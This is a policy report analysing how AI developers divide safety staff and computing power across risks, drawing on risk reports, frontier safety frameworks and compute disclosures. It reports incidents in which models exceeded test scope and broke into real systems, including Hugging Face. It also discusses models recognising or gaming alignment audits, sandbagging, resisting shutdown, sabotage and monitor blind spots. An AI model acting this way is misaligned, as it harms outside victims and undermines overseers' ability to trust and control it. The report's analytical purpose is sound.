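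A study that is right 90 per cent of the time is worth about 27 points, so more than 60 per cent of the value of perfect information comes from raising accuracy from 90 to 100 per cent. A developer might therefore do better to pay for one very good study than several poor ones, unless the poor ones make different mistakes and it can combine their results.

A study's value also depends on which kind of mistake it makes. A study that never misses the high case but raises a false alarm in 20 per cent of low cases is worth about 57 points, while one that never raises a false alarm but misses 20 per cent of high cases is worth only about 22. Missing a high case does more harm here because it leads the developer to leave a large risk understaffed.

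The study's value also depends on what the managers believed beforehand. A perfect study would be worth only 9 points if they thought the high case was 95 per cent likely, but 58 points if they thought it was 5 per cent likely. Managers who are fairly sure that a risk is small therefore have much more to gain from checking than those who are fairly sure that it is large.

### Safety tests as purchases of information

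Suppose a new model has a 10 per cent chance of being able to help someone build a weapon, and that this ability would cause an expected loss of 100 points. Safeguards would remove the danger, but they would use up 2 points in staff time and harmless questions refused. Without a test, the developer should add the safeguards, because they prevent an expected loss of 10 points. A perfect test would let the developer leave them out 90 per cent of the time, which is worth 1.8 points on average.

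A test that misses 10 per cent of dangerous models is worth about 0.8 points. If it misses 20 per cent, a model that passes still has about a 2.2 per cent chance of being dangerous, which is an expected loss of 2.2 points. That is more than the safeguards cost, so the developer should add them whatever the result. The test is worth nothing for this decision, even though it catches four in five dangerous models. When safeguards are cheap and the possible harm is large, it can make sense to skip the test and pay for the safeguards.

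Running a test can also do harm. The UK government's AI Security Institute asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which was its standard practice at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. When deciding whether to run a test, a developer should subtract the expected harm from the test's value.

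Bias audits take far fewer resources. Suppose there is an even chance that a model's hiring advice has a gap that does 6 points of harm, and that correcting it would take staff time that could remove 4 points of loss elsewhere. Without an audit, the developer should leave the advice alone, because a correction would prevent only 3 points on average. With a perfect audit, the developer would make the correction only when there is a gap, gaining 2 points half the time, so the audit is worth 1 point on average. In the two-case example, the last person on each team removes about 4 points a year, so the audit is worthwhile if it takes one person less than about three months.

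An audit can also show which way to correct a model. Most of the newer models that Gao and colleagues tested leaned the opposite way from the older one, so a developer that relied on the older model's result might push a newer model further the way it already leans. An audit is of no use to a developer that has already decided not to change the product, though regulators and applicants might use its results.

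An alignment audit looks for aims that a model may be hiding. A model that recognises the audit may behave well because it is being tested, a problem that bias audits largely avoid. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that it is hard to tell whether a company's training process has simply taught its models to game the published alignment tests. If models with and without hidden aims pass an audit equally often, a pass does not help the developer tell which kind of model it has.

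Nobody knows how accurate these audits are, because there is no collection of real models with known hidden aims to test them on. Researchers can get some idea by training models to misbehave and checking whether an audit catches them, but deliberately trained misbehaviour may be easier to spot than misbehaviour that arises naturally. Anthropic concluded from such work only that severe, widespread and unknown misalignment was "somewhat unlikely" in the models its report covered.

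In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic's overall judgement that the risk from misalignment was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. If they are right, the evidence supports using these models now, but similarly clean audit results would give much less support for using a stronger model.

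Incident monitoring looks for harm that has already started. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests that were supposed to be simulations. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three. Anthropic found the fourth later, when it was gathering material to share with METR and came across a set of transcripts the search had missed.

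The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, about 2 per cent, for signs of internet access such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found no other case of similar or greater severity. It could still have been worthwhile, because the value of a search depends on what it might have found, and another break-in would have meant more victims to notify and perhaps another fault to fix. However, Claude may share a blind spot with the Claude models whose behaviour it reviewed.

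### A test that could no longer settle the question

Developers also test whether their models can automate AI research and development. If the models can, AI may improve much faster, leaving less time for safety work. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report put the risk of a catastrophe from such automation at "very low" for Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. Part of its evidence was a survey of how staff used the model.

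METR thought the survey gave little evidence either way. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

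Those tests were becoming too easy for the best models. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that the model completes half the time. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called its newly expanded set of tasks "nearly saturated", meaning that the best models could do almost all of them. By August, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated too. A saturated test gives the same result for a model that can just about do the tasks and one that can do far more. It can still identify a weak model, but the best models were no longer weak at these tasks.

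METR then tried a more expensive kind of study, for which Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data and a private version of the August report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

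More access did not remove the uncertainty. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the central estimate as progress at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. A developer that planned to tighten its safeguards once the rate of progress had doubled could not tell from this range whether it had, and would have to decide how much doubt was enough to act on.

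Harder tasks keep tests informative for a while. In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons had reached up to 27 hours on new tasks and were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, models would catch up with tasks eight times as long as today's in about 11 months. Writing such tasks and paying skilled people to attempt them takes much longer than it did when tasks lasted an hour, so informative tests are becoming more expensive while their useful life stays short.

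### Gan's model of computing power

Gan offers a case in which an important fact has no value for a decision. The model follows one developer through a period of rapid progress that lasts 18 months at full speed. At the start 50 per cent of its computing power goes to research into stronger AI, 5 per cent to safety research and 45 per cent to customers. The danger is a permanent loss of human control, and its chance per month is roughly

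(risk of running a model this capable + risk of making it more capable) × exp(−S)

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Raising S by 0.69 halves the danger from then on. Half of the learning needs no dedicated computing power, because the developer learns from the models it has already released. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share, so doubling that share from 5 to 10 per cent speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

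A regulator chooses the shares of computing power to make catastrophe as unlikely as possible within two limits. Customers can lose services worth at most 11.5 per cent of what they would have received during the 18 months, and no advance in capability can arrive more than 12 months late. In the main version, customers can use all the computing power that research into stronger AI frees up when the period ends. If the regulator knows how safety research works, the best fixed division takes computing power from customers and raises safety's share to about 14.8 per cent, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 57.7 per cent.

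Gan then supposes the regulator must choose fixed shares without knowing which of 13 descriptions of safety research is true. The descriptions differ, for example, in how productive the research is, whether its lessons carry over to stronger models, and whether it also makes AI more capable. The shares must stay within both limits under every description. The regulator chooses the shares with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the extra chance of catastrophe compared with an informed regulator's choice.

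The worst-case regret is 5.90 percentage points. Learning for certain whether safety work also advances capability would reduce it to zero, while learning whether safety work is weakly productive would not change it. Safety work that also advances capability causes less delay and less loss to customers, so a regulator who knew this could accept more of it. The productivity of safety work does not affect how much the regulator can accept, and the possible ways to divide the budget rank in almost the same order whether productivity is high or low.

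The productivity of safety research still greatly affects the outcome. In a case with weak productivity, lessons that carry over poorly and a boost to capability, the chosen shares leave a 98 per cent chance of catastrophe. The regulator would badly want to know if it were in that situation, perhaps so that it could demand a complete halt, but the model doesn't include a halt as an option.

The model's inputs are scenario judgements, mostly taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also treats the information as free and always correct, and leaves out rules that change as people learn. Gan says the exercise does not show what measuring productivity is worth in general.

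The model covers one danger, but the developer in the staffing example has four, which changes the answer about productivity. Suppose the untreated loss from misalignment is known to be 5,000 points, but work on it has a 50% chance of being as effective as work on the other risks and a 50% chance of achieving nothing. Finding out which is true would be worth about 96 points, more than a perfect study of the size of the risk in the two-case example. If the work achieves nothing, the developer can move everyone to bias, misuse and reliability, an option Gan's regulator does not have.

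### Studies that come too late

The perfect study is worth 74 points only if its result arrives before any harm occurs. Suppose instead that the study takes six months and the harm is spread evenly over the year. If the developer keeps 68 people on misalignment until the result arrives, the study is worth half as much, about 37 points.

If the developer keeps only the 9 people it would need in the low case and waits for proof before adding more, its expected loss for the year is about 985 points, almost three times the loss with no study. Waiting this way is better than running no study only if the study finishes within about 19 days. Most of the danger in "more research first" comes from what the developer does while it waits, so it should act on its best guess in the meantime.

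Late results are a bigger problem when the harm is irreversible, because one that arrives after a catastrophe can't improve any later decision. A developer can delay a release until the study is finished, which protects the public but loses sales. Even then, models being tested inside the company can still be dangerous, as OpenAI's incident in July showed.

Reviews of fast-moving technology also tend to be out of date by the time they are published. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that neither it nor Anthropic's February report applied to Claude Mythos Preview, a newer and stronger model. METR's finding that the July models might have crossed the early warning threshold came out in November, almost four months after the date it concerned. Such findings can still guide decisions about the next model, but they mostly come too late to affect decisions about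 the models they describe.

A developer might also commission a study because it would rather not act. Moving 50 people or delaying a product is unpopular, whereas few colleagues object to gathering more evidence. One safeguard is to write down, before the study begins, what the developer will do after each possible result and by what date. If nobody can name a result that would change the plan, the study isn't meant to inform the decision. Ambiguous results are harder to plan for, and METR's work at Anthropic suggests they will be common, so the developer also needs to say what it will do if the study is inconclusive.

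### Studies of what is easy to study

Researchers prefer questions they can answer. A team testing for bias with matched résumés can produce a clear result in weeks, while a team looking for hidden aims in a model may work for a year and still not know how far to trust its findings. This preference is part of a wider tendency to focus on measurable harms, which calculating the value of information partly corrects. In the examples above, a perfect bias audit is worth 1 point, while a study of misalignment that is wrong one time in five is worth 13. Because it addresses a larger uncertainty, the misalignment study is the better purchase despite its errors, as long as it costs less than 12 points more than the audit.

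The correction works only if the developer has some idea how accurate the rough study is. At 60 per cent accuracy, the study of misalignment is worth no more than the bias audit and would almost certainly cost more. A developer that doesn't know whether its alignment audits are right 60 or 95 per cent of the time can't tell whether they are worth less than one of its 100 staff or as many as ten. It may first need to spend on testing the audits.

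The calculation also requires a list of possible results, which puts exploratory work at a disadvantage. Someone who reads transcripts without a fixed question may discover a kind of failure that nobody had listed. Cotra argues that investigations of AI companies should be more exploratory, with outsiders forming hypotheses about loss of control and finding creative ways to test them, because the companies' current claims are too imprecise to verify. A developer can't calculate the value of such work in advance, but it could set aside a small share of the budget for it and judge the results after a year.

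Cotra also wants investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly because companies learn about one another's safety work mainly through public documents. A study that justifies three staff at a single developer would justify 15 if five similar developers could all use the result, but a developer that counts only its own benefit will not assign that many. Publication can also have drawbacks. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative about the pace of its research, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster.

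## What developers' own policies put first

Developers publish very little about how they weigh work on bias against work on misalignment. They do publish frontier safety policies, in which a company names the severe risks it tests for and commits to certain protections once a model becomes capable enough. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies. The threats these policies most often cover are help with biological weapons, hacking, and AI that automates AI research.

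### How a threshold allocates effort

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025) is typical. It has three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. For weapons, a model reaches the High threshold if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process of making one without human intervention. OpenAI won't release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model needs safeguards even during development.

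OpenAI's policy sets minimum standards. Once a model crosses a threshold, OpenAI has to put the required protections in place, whether or not the same people could prevent more harm by working on something else.

Responding to a risk threshold can delay a developer's work and take substantial computing power, as OpenAI found with its model Astra. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then began monitoring all use of Astra with software tools and required its strictest security for any work involving the model. Many training and testing jobs had to wait until engineers had moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment work. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power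 as the work being monitored. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold.

### OpenAI's criteria for tracking a risk

Thresholds only help with risks that have them, so the choice of categories matters at least as much as the level of each threshold. OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
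2. Measurable: it can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
4. Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

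OpenAI has not published a verdict on bias or reliability failure under each criterion, but it is fairly easy to work out how typical cases would do:

| Risk | Plausible | Measurable | Severe | Net new | Instantaneous or irremediable | Where OpenAI puts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring advice | Doubtful at this scale | The bias is | No | Only in scale | Mostly not | Outside the framework |
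| Misuse for weapons or large-scale hacking | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Tracked |
| Misuse for ordinary fraud | Doubtful at this scale | Partly | Only if small losses add up | Partly | Mostly not | Outside the framework |
| Reliability failure | For agents running vital systems | Error rates are, rare disasters hardly | Seldom | Partly | Sometimes | Outside the framework |
| Misalignment through AI self-improvement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Tracked |
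| Misalignment through sabotage or escape | Yes | Not well enough yet | Yes | Yes | Yes | "Research Categories" |

The main reason bias doesn't qualify is that its harm is too small. The biased hiring model in the earlier invented example would have to process 10 billion applications and cause 20 million lost jobs to do $200 billion of damage, even if nobody subtracted the gains of the people hired instead.

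A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company complies with European and Californian law, and uses a much lower legal threshold. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses "arising from a single incident". The biased model would cause $1 billion of losses over 50 million applications, a conceivable number for a widely used hiring system. But those losses would come from 100,000 separate lost jobs rather than a single incident, so the bias would probably still not count.

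Reliability failures fit the Preparedness Framework poorly for a different reason. The framework lists abilities that become dangerous as models improve, whereas mistakes usually come from a lack of ability. A stronger model may make fewer mistakes, so there is no obvious level of capability at which extra protection should begin. The danger depends more on what people let the model do than on how capable it is.

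The risks OpenAI tracks include misalignment only in part. OpenAI tracks self-improvement partly because very fast progress could outrun people's ability to control AI. A model reaches the Critical threshold for self-improvement if it produces a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. The Research Categories include a model's ability to act for long periods without direction, deliberately do badly on tests, copy itself and resist shutdown, and undermine its safeguards. OpenAI works on ways to measure these abilities but has not set High or Critical thresholds for them.

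OpenAI's policy still requires some protection against misalignment, but only once a model is dangerous in some other way. A model that is High or Critical in a tracked category also needs a report on safeguards against misalignment, and a model that is High for hacking needs such safeguards before large-scale use inside the company. Nuclear weapons plainly could cause severe harm, but they are also a Research Category because much of the necessary information is classified and OpenAI cannot fully study the risk outside a classified setting.

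Persuasion was a category in the first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023. OpenAI has since dropped it, having decided that it did not meet the new criteria. The company now handles persuasion through rules on how its models should behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of influence operations. Fortune (2025) reported that experts were split over the new version. Some praised its clearer categories and its attention to models that copy themselves or evade safeguards, while others were worried. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi objected that OpenAI was downgrading or excluding key risks.

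The law has since brought part of that risk back into OpenAI's policies. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) published on 28 May, covers "harmful manipulation", such as election interference, alongside hacking, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and has not worked out risk levels for it, as it has for the other risks. It thinks watching how people use a released model will help more than testing the model beforehand. OpenAI still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

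That foundation is due for revision. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it needed a broader approach, but it has not yet published a third version of its policy. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should have to document the safety of every frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, arranges safeguards by stage, from research to internal use to public release. A policy organized by stage could cover a dangerous training run before anyone knew which category the danger belonged to.

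### Google DeepMind's reasons for its priorities

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind sorted severe risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and concentrated on the first two. A mistake here means harm that the AI system did not know it would cause. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single one at fault.

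The company set mistakes aside because it expected ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual release, to reduce them greatly, as it does in other industries. It also thought mistakes were less likely to cause severe harm than misuse or misalignment, where a person or a model may be working against the safeguards. It left structural risks out of the paper because one developer's technical work can do little about them, and each would need its own remedy, often through new norms or institutions.

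These arguments concern what a particular kind of work can add, so they come closer to addressing marginal returns than OpenAI's criteria do. They are sound for faults that testing finds and engineers want to fix, but weaker for errors that testing and gradual release may never reveal, such as an unnoticed wrong diagnosis. The paper was about harm on a scale that would significantly damage humanity, and none of the four areas is devoted to bias.

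Google DeepMind's policy covers more kinds of risk than OpenAI's. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced the policy's third version on 22 September 2025 and was last updated in April 2026. According to METR, this version covers harmful manipulation and misalignment as well as weapons, hacking and AI research. The two leading developers thus list different risks despite having much the same evidence. OpenAI waits until it can measure a risk well before setting a threshold for it, while Google DeepMind has already written thresholds for misalignment.

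### The threats in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 was the first under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It covers four threats:

| Threat | Main protections in February 2026 | Anthropic's rating of the remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Filters that block dangerous answers, payments to people who find ways round them, checks on users with exemptions, protection against theft of the model | Very low but not negligible |
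| New kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Monitoring of what models can do | Low, with substantial uncertainty |
| Sabotage by an AI model inside an important organisation | Monitoring, security controls, alignment audits | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development | Monitoring of research ability, checks for dangerous goals | Very low |

The protections do not match the risk ratings. New kinds of weapon had the highest remaining risk, but the only protection listed for them was continued checks on what models could do. Anthropic judged that its best model couldn't yet help well-resourced groups make such weapons, so it saw no need for stronger measures. Known weapons probably have a lower rating partly because the company was already spending heavily on protection against them, as with some of the risks that EPA ranked low.

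Anthropic explains in an appendix how it chose the four risks. It preferred concentrating on a few to "spreading ourselves thin" over many, and hoped that the resulting safeguards would partly carry over to others. It looked first for risks that were both highly damaging and highly likely, sometimes making a rough estimate of expected loss and sometimes judging informally. AI also had to add clearly to the danger, and the scenario had to make sense in light of history, so attacks that have been rare or mild rank lower unless AI is likely to change the pattern. Finally, the company considered whether work on one threat would help with others, and whether it could expect early warning, since less warning is a reason to put more into prevention.

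The case for including sabotage is that it could make a later catastrophe more likely, even though it might not kill anyone directly. For example, a model could falsify safety research or insert flaws in code. Anthropic gives the example of a 50 per cent increase in the likelihood of the catastrophes it worries about most. If those catastrophes have an expected loss of 100 points, that increase would add 50, which is enough for sabotage to rank with them.

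These criteria explicitly include expected loss but not measurability. They also omit the cost and effectiveness of the work, so the appendix explains why Anthropic watches these four threats but not how it should divide staff among them.

The August report again had sections on misalignment in high-stakes settings and on automated research, which METR reviewed. Anthropic leaves many other harms to its Usage Policy and to separate teams. Its Safeguards researchers work on child safety, self-harm, political bias and users' delusions. A threat intelligence team tracks the use of its models in cyberattacks. Cyberattacks were not among February's four threats, although OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have thresholds for them. Other researchers study effects on jobs. The risk report covers reliability only as part of sabotage, because Anthropic counts innocent mistakes in especially high-stakes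 situations as one way a model could do that kind of damage.

### Where bias and ordinary errors go

Developers mostly discuss bias and errors in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 has about three pages on bias, seven on honesty and factual accuracy, 68 on alignment, and 38 on the tests that the Responsible Scaling Policy calls for. Page counts are a poor measure of effort, since a short section may reflect months of work. The two bias sections cover political even-handedness and a standard set of questions that test for stereotypes, and neither includes an audit of hiring advice like the one by Gao and colleagues.

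The results also affect decisions differently. For Opus 4.6, specialist teams tested the model's abilities in biology, hacking and AI research and wrote a report, which a separate team criticised. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided which level of protection the model needed. Bias and factual errors may have influenced the release in other ways, but they had no protection levels that could delay it.

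Companies could cover these harms in the same policy. METR found that Cohere's framework covers illegal discrimination and insecure code, while NVIDIA's covers unlawful discrimination on a large scale. Both companies consider risks in particular fields of use, not only catastrophes. Cohere has a reason to care about discrimination because it sells its models to businesses, and those businesses may be sued by their customers and job applicants.

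An advantage of handling bias and catastrophic risk through separate processes is that nobody has to decide how many unfair rejections are as bad as a death, and a manager alarmed by a tiny chance of extinction can't simply take over the bias team's budget. But the teams still share the company's staff, computing power and release time. Deciding the size of each team therefore means trading off bias against catastrophe, even if nobody describes it that way.

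The arrangement is also lopsided when a threshold suddenly calls for more staff. Start from the best division in the earlier example with 100 staff, and suppose a new model triples the untreated loss from misuse to 600 points and crosses a threshold, and the required protections take 57 people. The other three teams must give up 20:

| Response | Bias | Misuse | Reliability | Misalignment | Total loss |
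|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves | 23 | 37 | 31 | 9 | 190 |
| All 20 come from bias | 3 | 57 | 31 | 9 | 184 |
| The three teams share the cut | 16 | 57 | 24 | 3 | 168 |
| Best division with no threshold | 17 | 53 | 26 | 4 | 167 |

The threshold itself does almost no harm here, since 57 is close to the best number of people to have on misuse. But most of the benefit disappears if the company takes all 20 people from the bias team. A manager under pressure to release a model could easily do that, because the bias team has no minimum of its own, so the move breaks no published commitment.

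### What the law requires

European law comes closest to regulating the safety budget. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter commit to give the people responsible for managing systemic risks (severe risks from the most capable models) "appropriate resources", including staff, money, computing power and access to information. Their management bodies must oversee how these resources are allocated.

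The code sets no amounts or shares. "Appropriate" means appropriate to the systemic risks from the company's own models. A regulator could therefore object that a developer had too few people to manage those risks, but would struggle to show that five of them should move from work on hacking to work on loss of control. Signatories must also consider risks to fundamental rights, which could include discrimination on a very large scale. Every signatory must treat four risks as systemic, the same four that OpenAI covers in its Frontier Governance Framework.

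OpenAI has published a document that makes its American company responsible for complying with California's law and OpenAI Ireland, overseen by its own board, responsible for complying with the European code. The document gives no figures for staff, money or computing power.

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk, and to explain how they define and assess the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose such a risk. The European code also requires the levels of risk to be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has already reached. Both push effort towards risks with thresholds, but neither requires a particular division of effort between bias, misuse, reliability and misalignment.

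Discrimination law gives developers a separate reason to work on bias. It mostly works through lawsuits brought after the harm has occurred, such as the one against Workday, and it doesn't specify how many people a developer should assign to bias beforehand.

### The case for and against thresholds

Outsiders can check a threshold more easily than a calculation of expected loss. If a company has written that a model with certain abilities needs certain safeguards, an evaluator can test the model and ask to see the safeguards. No outsider could verify a claim that the last person added to each team reduces expected loss by the same amount. METR found that nine of the twelve policies set thresholds, nine set conditions for stopping a release, and eight set conditions for stopping development.

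Companies can also agree on a threshold before they have a finished product and a launch date. Astra is evidence that this helps, because OpenAI delayed valuable work on its own model. However, the July break-in was another reason for the delay.

OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule that out. This protects the public from a missed danger, but the safeguards may turn out to be unnecessary. Such uncertainty is also becoming more common. Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out the next thresholds for Opus 4.6 was "becoming increasingly difficult", because the model had reached or passed many of the scores it needed to stay under to show that it was safely below them.

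The commitments are less strict than they appear. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch considered the 2025 version clearly better than the old one but totally inadequate on misalignment, and complained that it generally did not specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it would have to announce the change, judge that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the competitor. These limits are sensible, but they still allow competitive pressure to weaken OpenAI's requirements.

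In 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached a Critical level, but Astra reached that level before the update. The framework called for a halt to further development until the company had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In August, when the evidence was still preliminary, OpenAI let some training and testing of Astra continue under its new security rules and paused the rest.

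Even a strict threshold leaves many decisions open. If a new model crosses two thresholds and the company has only enough engineers to deal with one quickly, the policy doesn't determine which to handle first. Staff also can't tell from the policy whether a risk just above its threshold deserves two more people or twenty. A model just below a threshold may need almost no extra protection under the policy, although it is nearly as dangerous as one just above.

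Thresholds also depend on the company's estimate of what its model can do. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated the model. For any model at least as capable as one called Sol, OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing with tools. The broader rule should catch more surprises, but the company will also use computing power to monitor many runs in which nothing goes wrong.

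## What is known about staff, computing power and research at the labs

A frontier safety policy can require a developer to protect against hacking without specifying how many people will do the work. Outsiders would need figures for the staff, computing power and money devoted to each risk to see how a developer divides its safety budget, but no leading developer appears to publish them. Companies have disclosed a few totals, and journalists and researchers have made estimates by counting people, job advertisements or papers. Most of these figures combine several risks, and the people who produced them counted different things as safety.

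### Computing power for safety research at Anthropic

The most direct disclosure is Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. Anthropic estimated that about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July went to safety research, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

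Anthropic made the estimate itself and used a narrow definition of safety research, which excluded work that also made models more capable. The 6 per cent therefore might not include a method that gets a model to follow instructions more closely, even if its inventors wanted to make the model easier to control. Anthropic also left out the computing power used for safety classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers. These classifiers are among its main protections against misuse, so the figure excludes much of what the company does about that risk.

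Anthropic calls the estimate conservative and points out that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a leading model. Bias testing needs especially little. In the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo made only about 48,000 short decisions. A large developer could probably repeat such an audit every week without visibly changing the percentage of its computing power used for safety.

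A single week can also be unrepresentative. Suppose a company uses 100 units of computing power for research, of which 6 go to safety and 50 to one large training run. When the run ends, the company uses those 50 units to serve customers instead. Safety's share of research then doubles to 12 per cent, although the safety teams still have only 6 units.

Anthropic also says that safety received about 12 per cent of the computing power used for research and development carried out by AI systems. If the overall figure of 6 per cent includes this work, safety must have received less than 6 per cent of the rest. For example, if AI systems' work took a quarter of the computing power, safety would have received 4 per cent of the remaining three quarters. Large training runs may explain the difference, because they use a lot of computing power whether people or AI systems plan them.

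Anthropic published these measurements days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the company chose to track computing power partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Measuring how fast AI is advancing requires separating safety research from work on stronger models, but not separating research on bias from research on misalignment. IT之家 adds that the measurements are prototypes, and that comparing companies would require a common method and independent checks. Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators with access similar to that of its internal risk assessment teams.

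### How the definition changes the percentage

Some researchers want every leading developer to publish figures of this kind. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much computing power goes to AI research, safety research and outside customers. Independent auditors would check that the computing power they can see is used as the company claims, and that the company hasn't hidden any from them.

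Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, show what a disclosure might look like. In their made-up example, 64 per cent of a company's computing power goes to research that makes AI more capable, 4 per cent to other research, 4 per cent to safeguard classifiers and 19 per cent to customers, and 7 per cent is idle. The percentages add up to slightly less than 100. If all of the "other research" is safety research, the company could describe the same week in at least four ways:

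| What the company counts as safety | What it compares this with | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | All computing power | 4% |
| Safety research | All research | 6% |
| Safety research and classifiers | All computing power | 8% |
| Safety research and classifiers | All research and classifiers | 11% |

A company that wanted to look careful would choose the last row. A critic would choose the first, and neither would be lying.

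Larsen and Dean then imagine the same company after a slowdown. Research on stronger AI falls to 19 per cent of computing power, while the other research rises to 11 per cent. The other research's share of all research computing power grows sixfold, from 6 to 37 per cent, but the amount of computing power it receives less than triples. Most of the change in its share comes from the cut to research on stronger AI.

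Auditors would also need a rule for research that serves both safety and capabilities. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, think it is much better to label harmless work as capability research than to label capability research as something else. They worry that companies would otherwise rename their projects to escape a limit. They also treat activities that need little computing power as negligible. Both choices make sense for slowing AI down, but they would make the disclosures a poor measure of safety effort. Research that serves both purposes would tend to count as capability research, and most work on bias would be treated as negligible.

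A total for safety is enough for some questions, such as Gan's question of whether extra computing power for safety should come from customers or from capability research. Judging whether a developer should move ten people from work on misuse to work on bias would require a disclosure that divides the 4 per cent further, and neither Lifland's categories nor Larsen and Dean's example does so.

### OpenAI's pledge of 20 per cent

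In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people. It publicly promised that, over the next four years, this work would get a fifth of the computing power the company had obtained by then. All of it was for a single risk, what this report calls catastrophic misalignment.

Less than a year later, OpenAI disbanded the team. In a Fortune article, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said it never received anything close to the promised share. It got far less in the company's regular budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could also ask for extra computing power between reviews, but the same people said senior managers routinely turned the team down.

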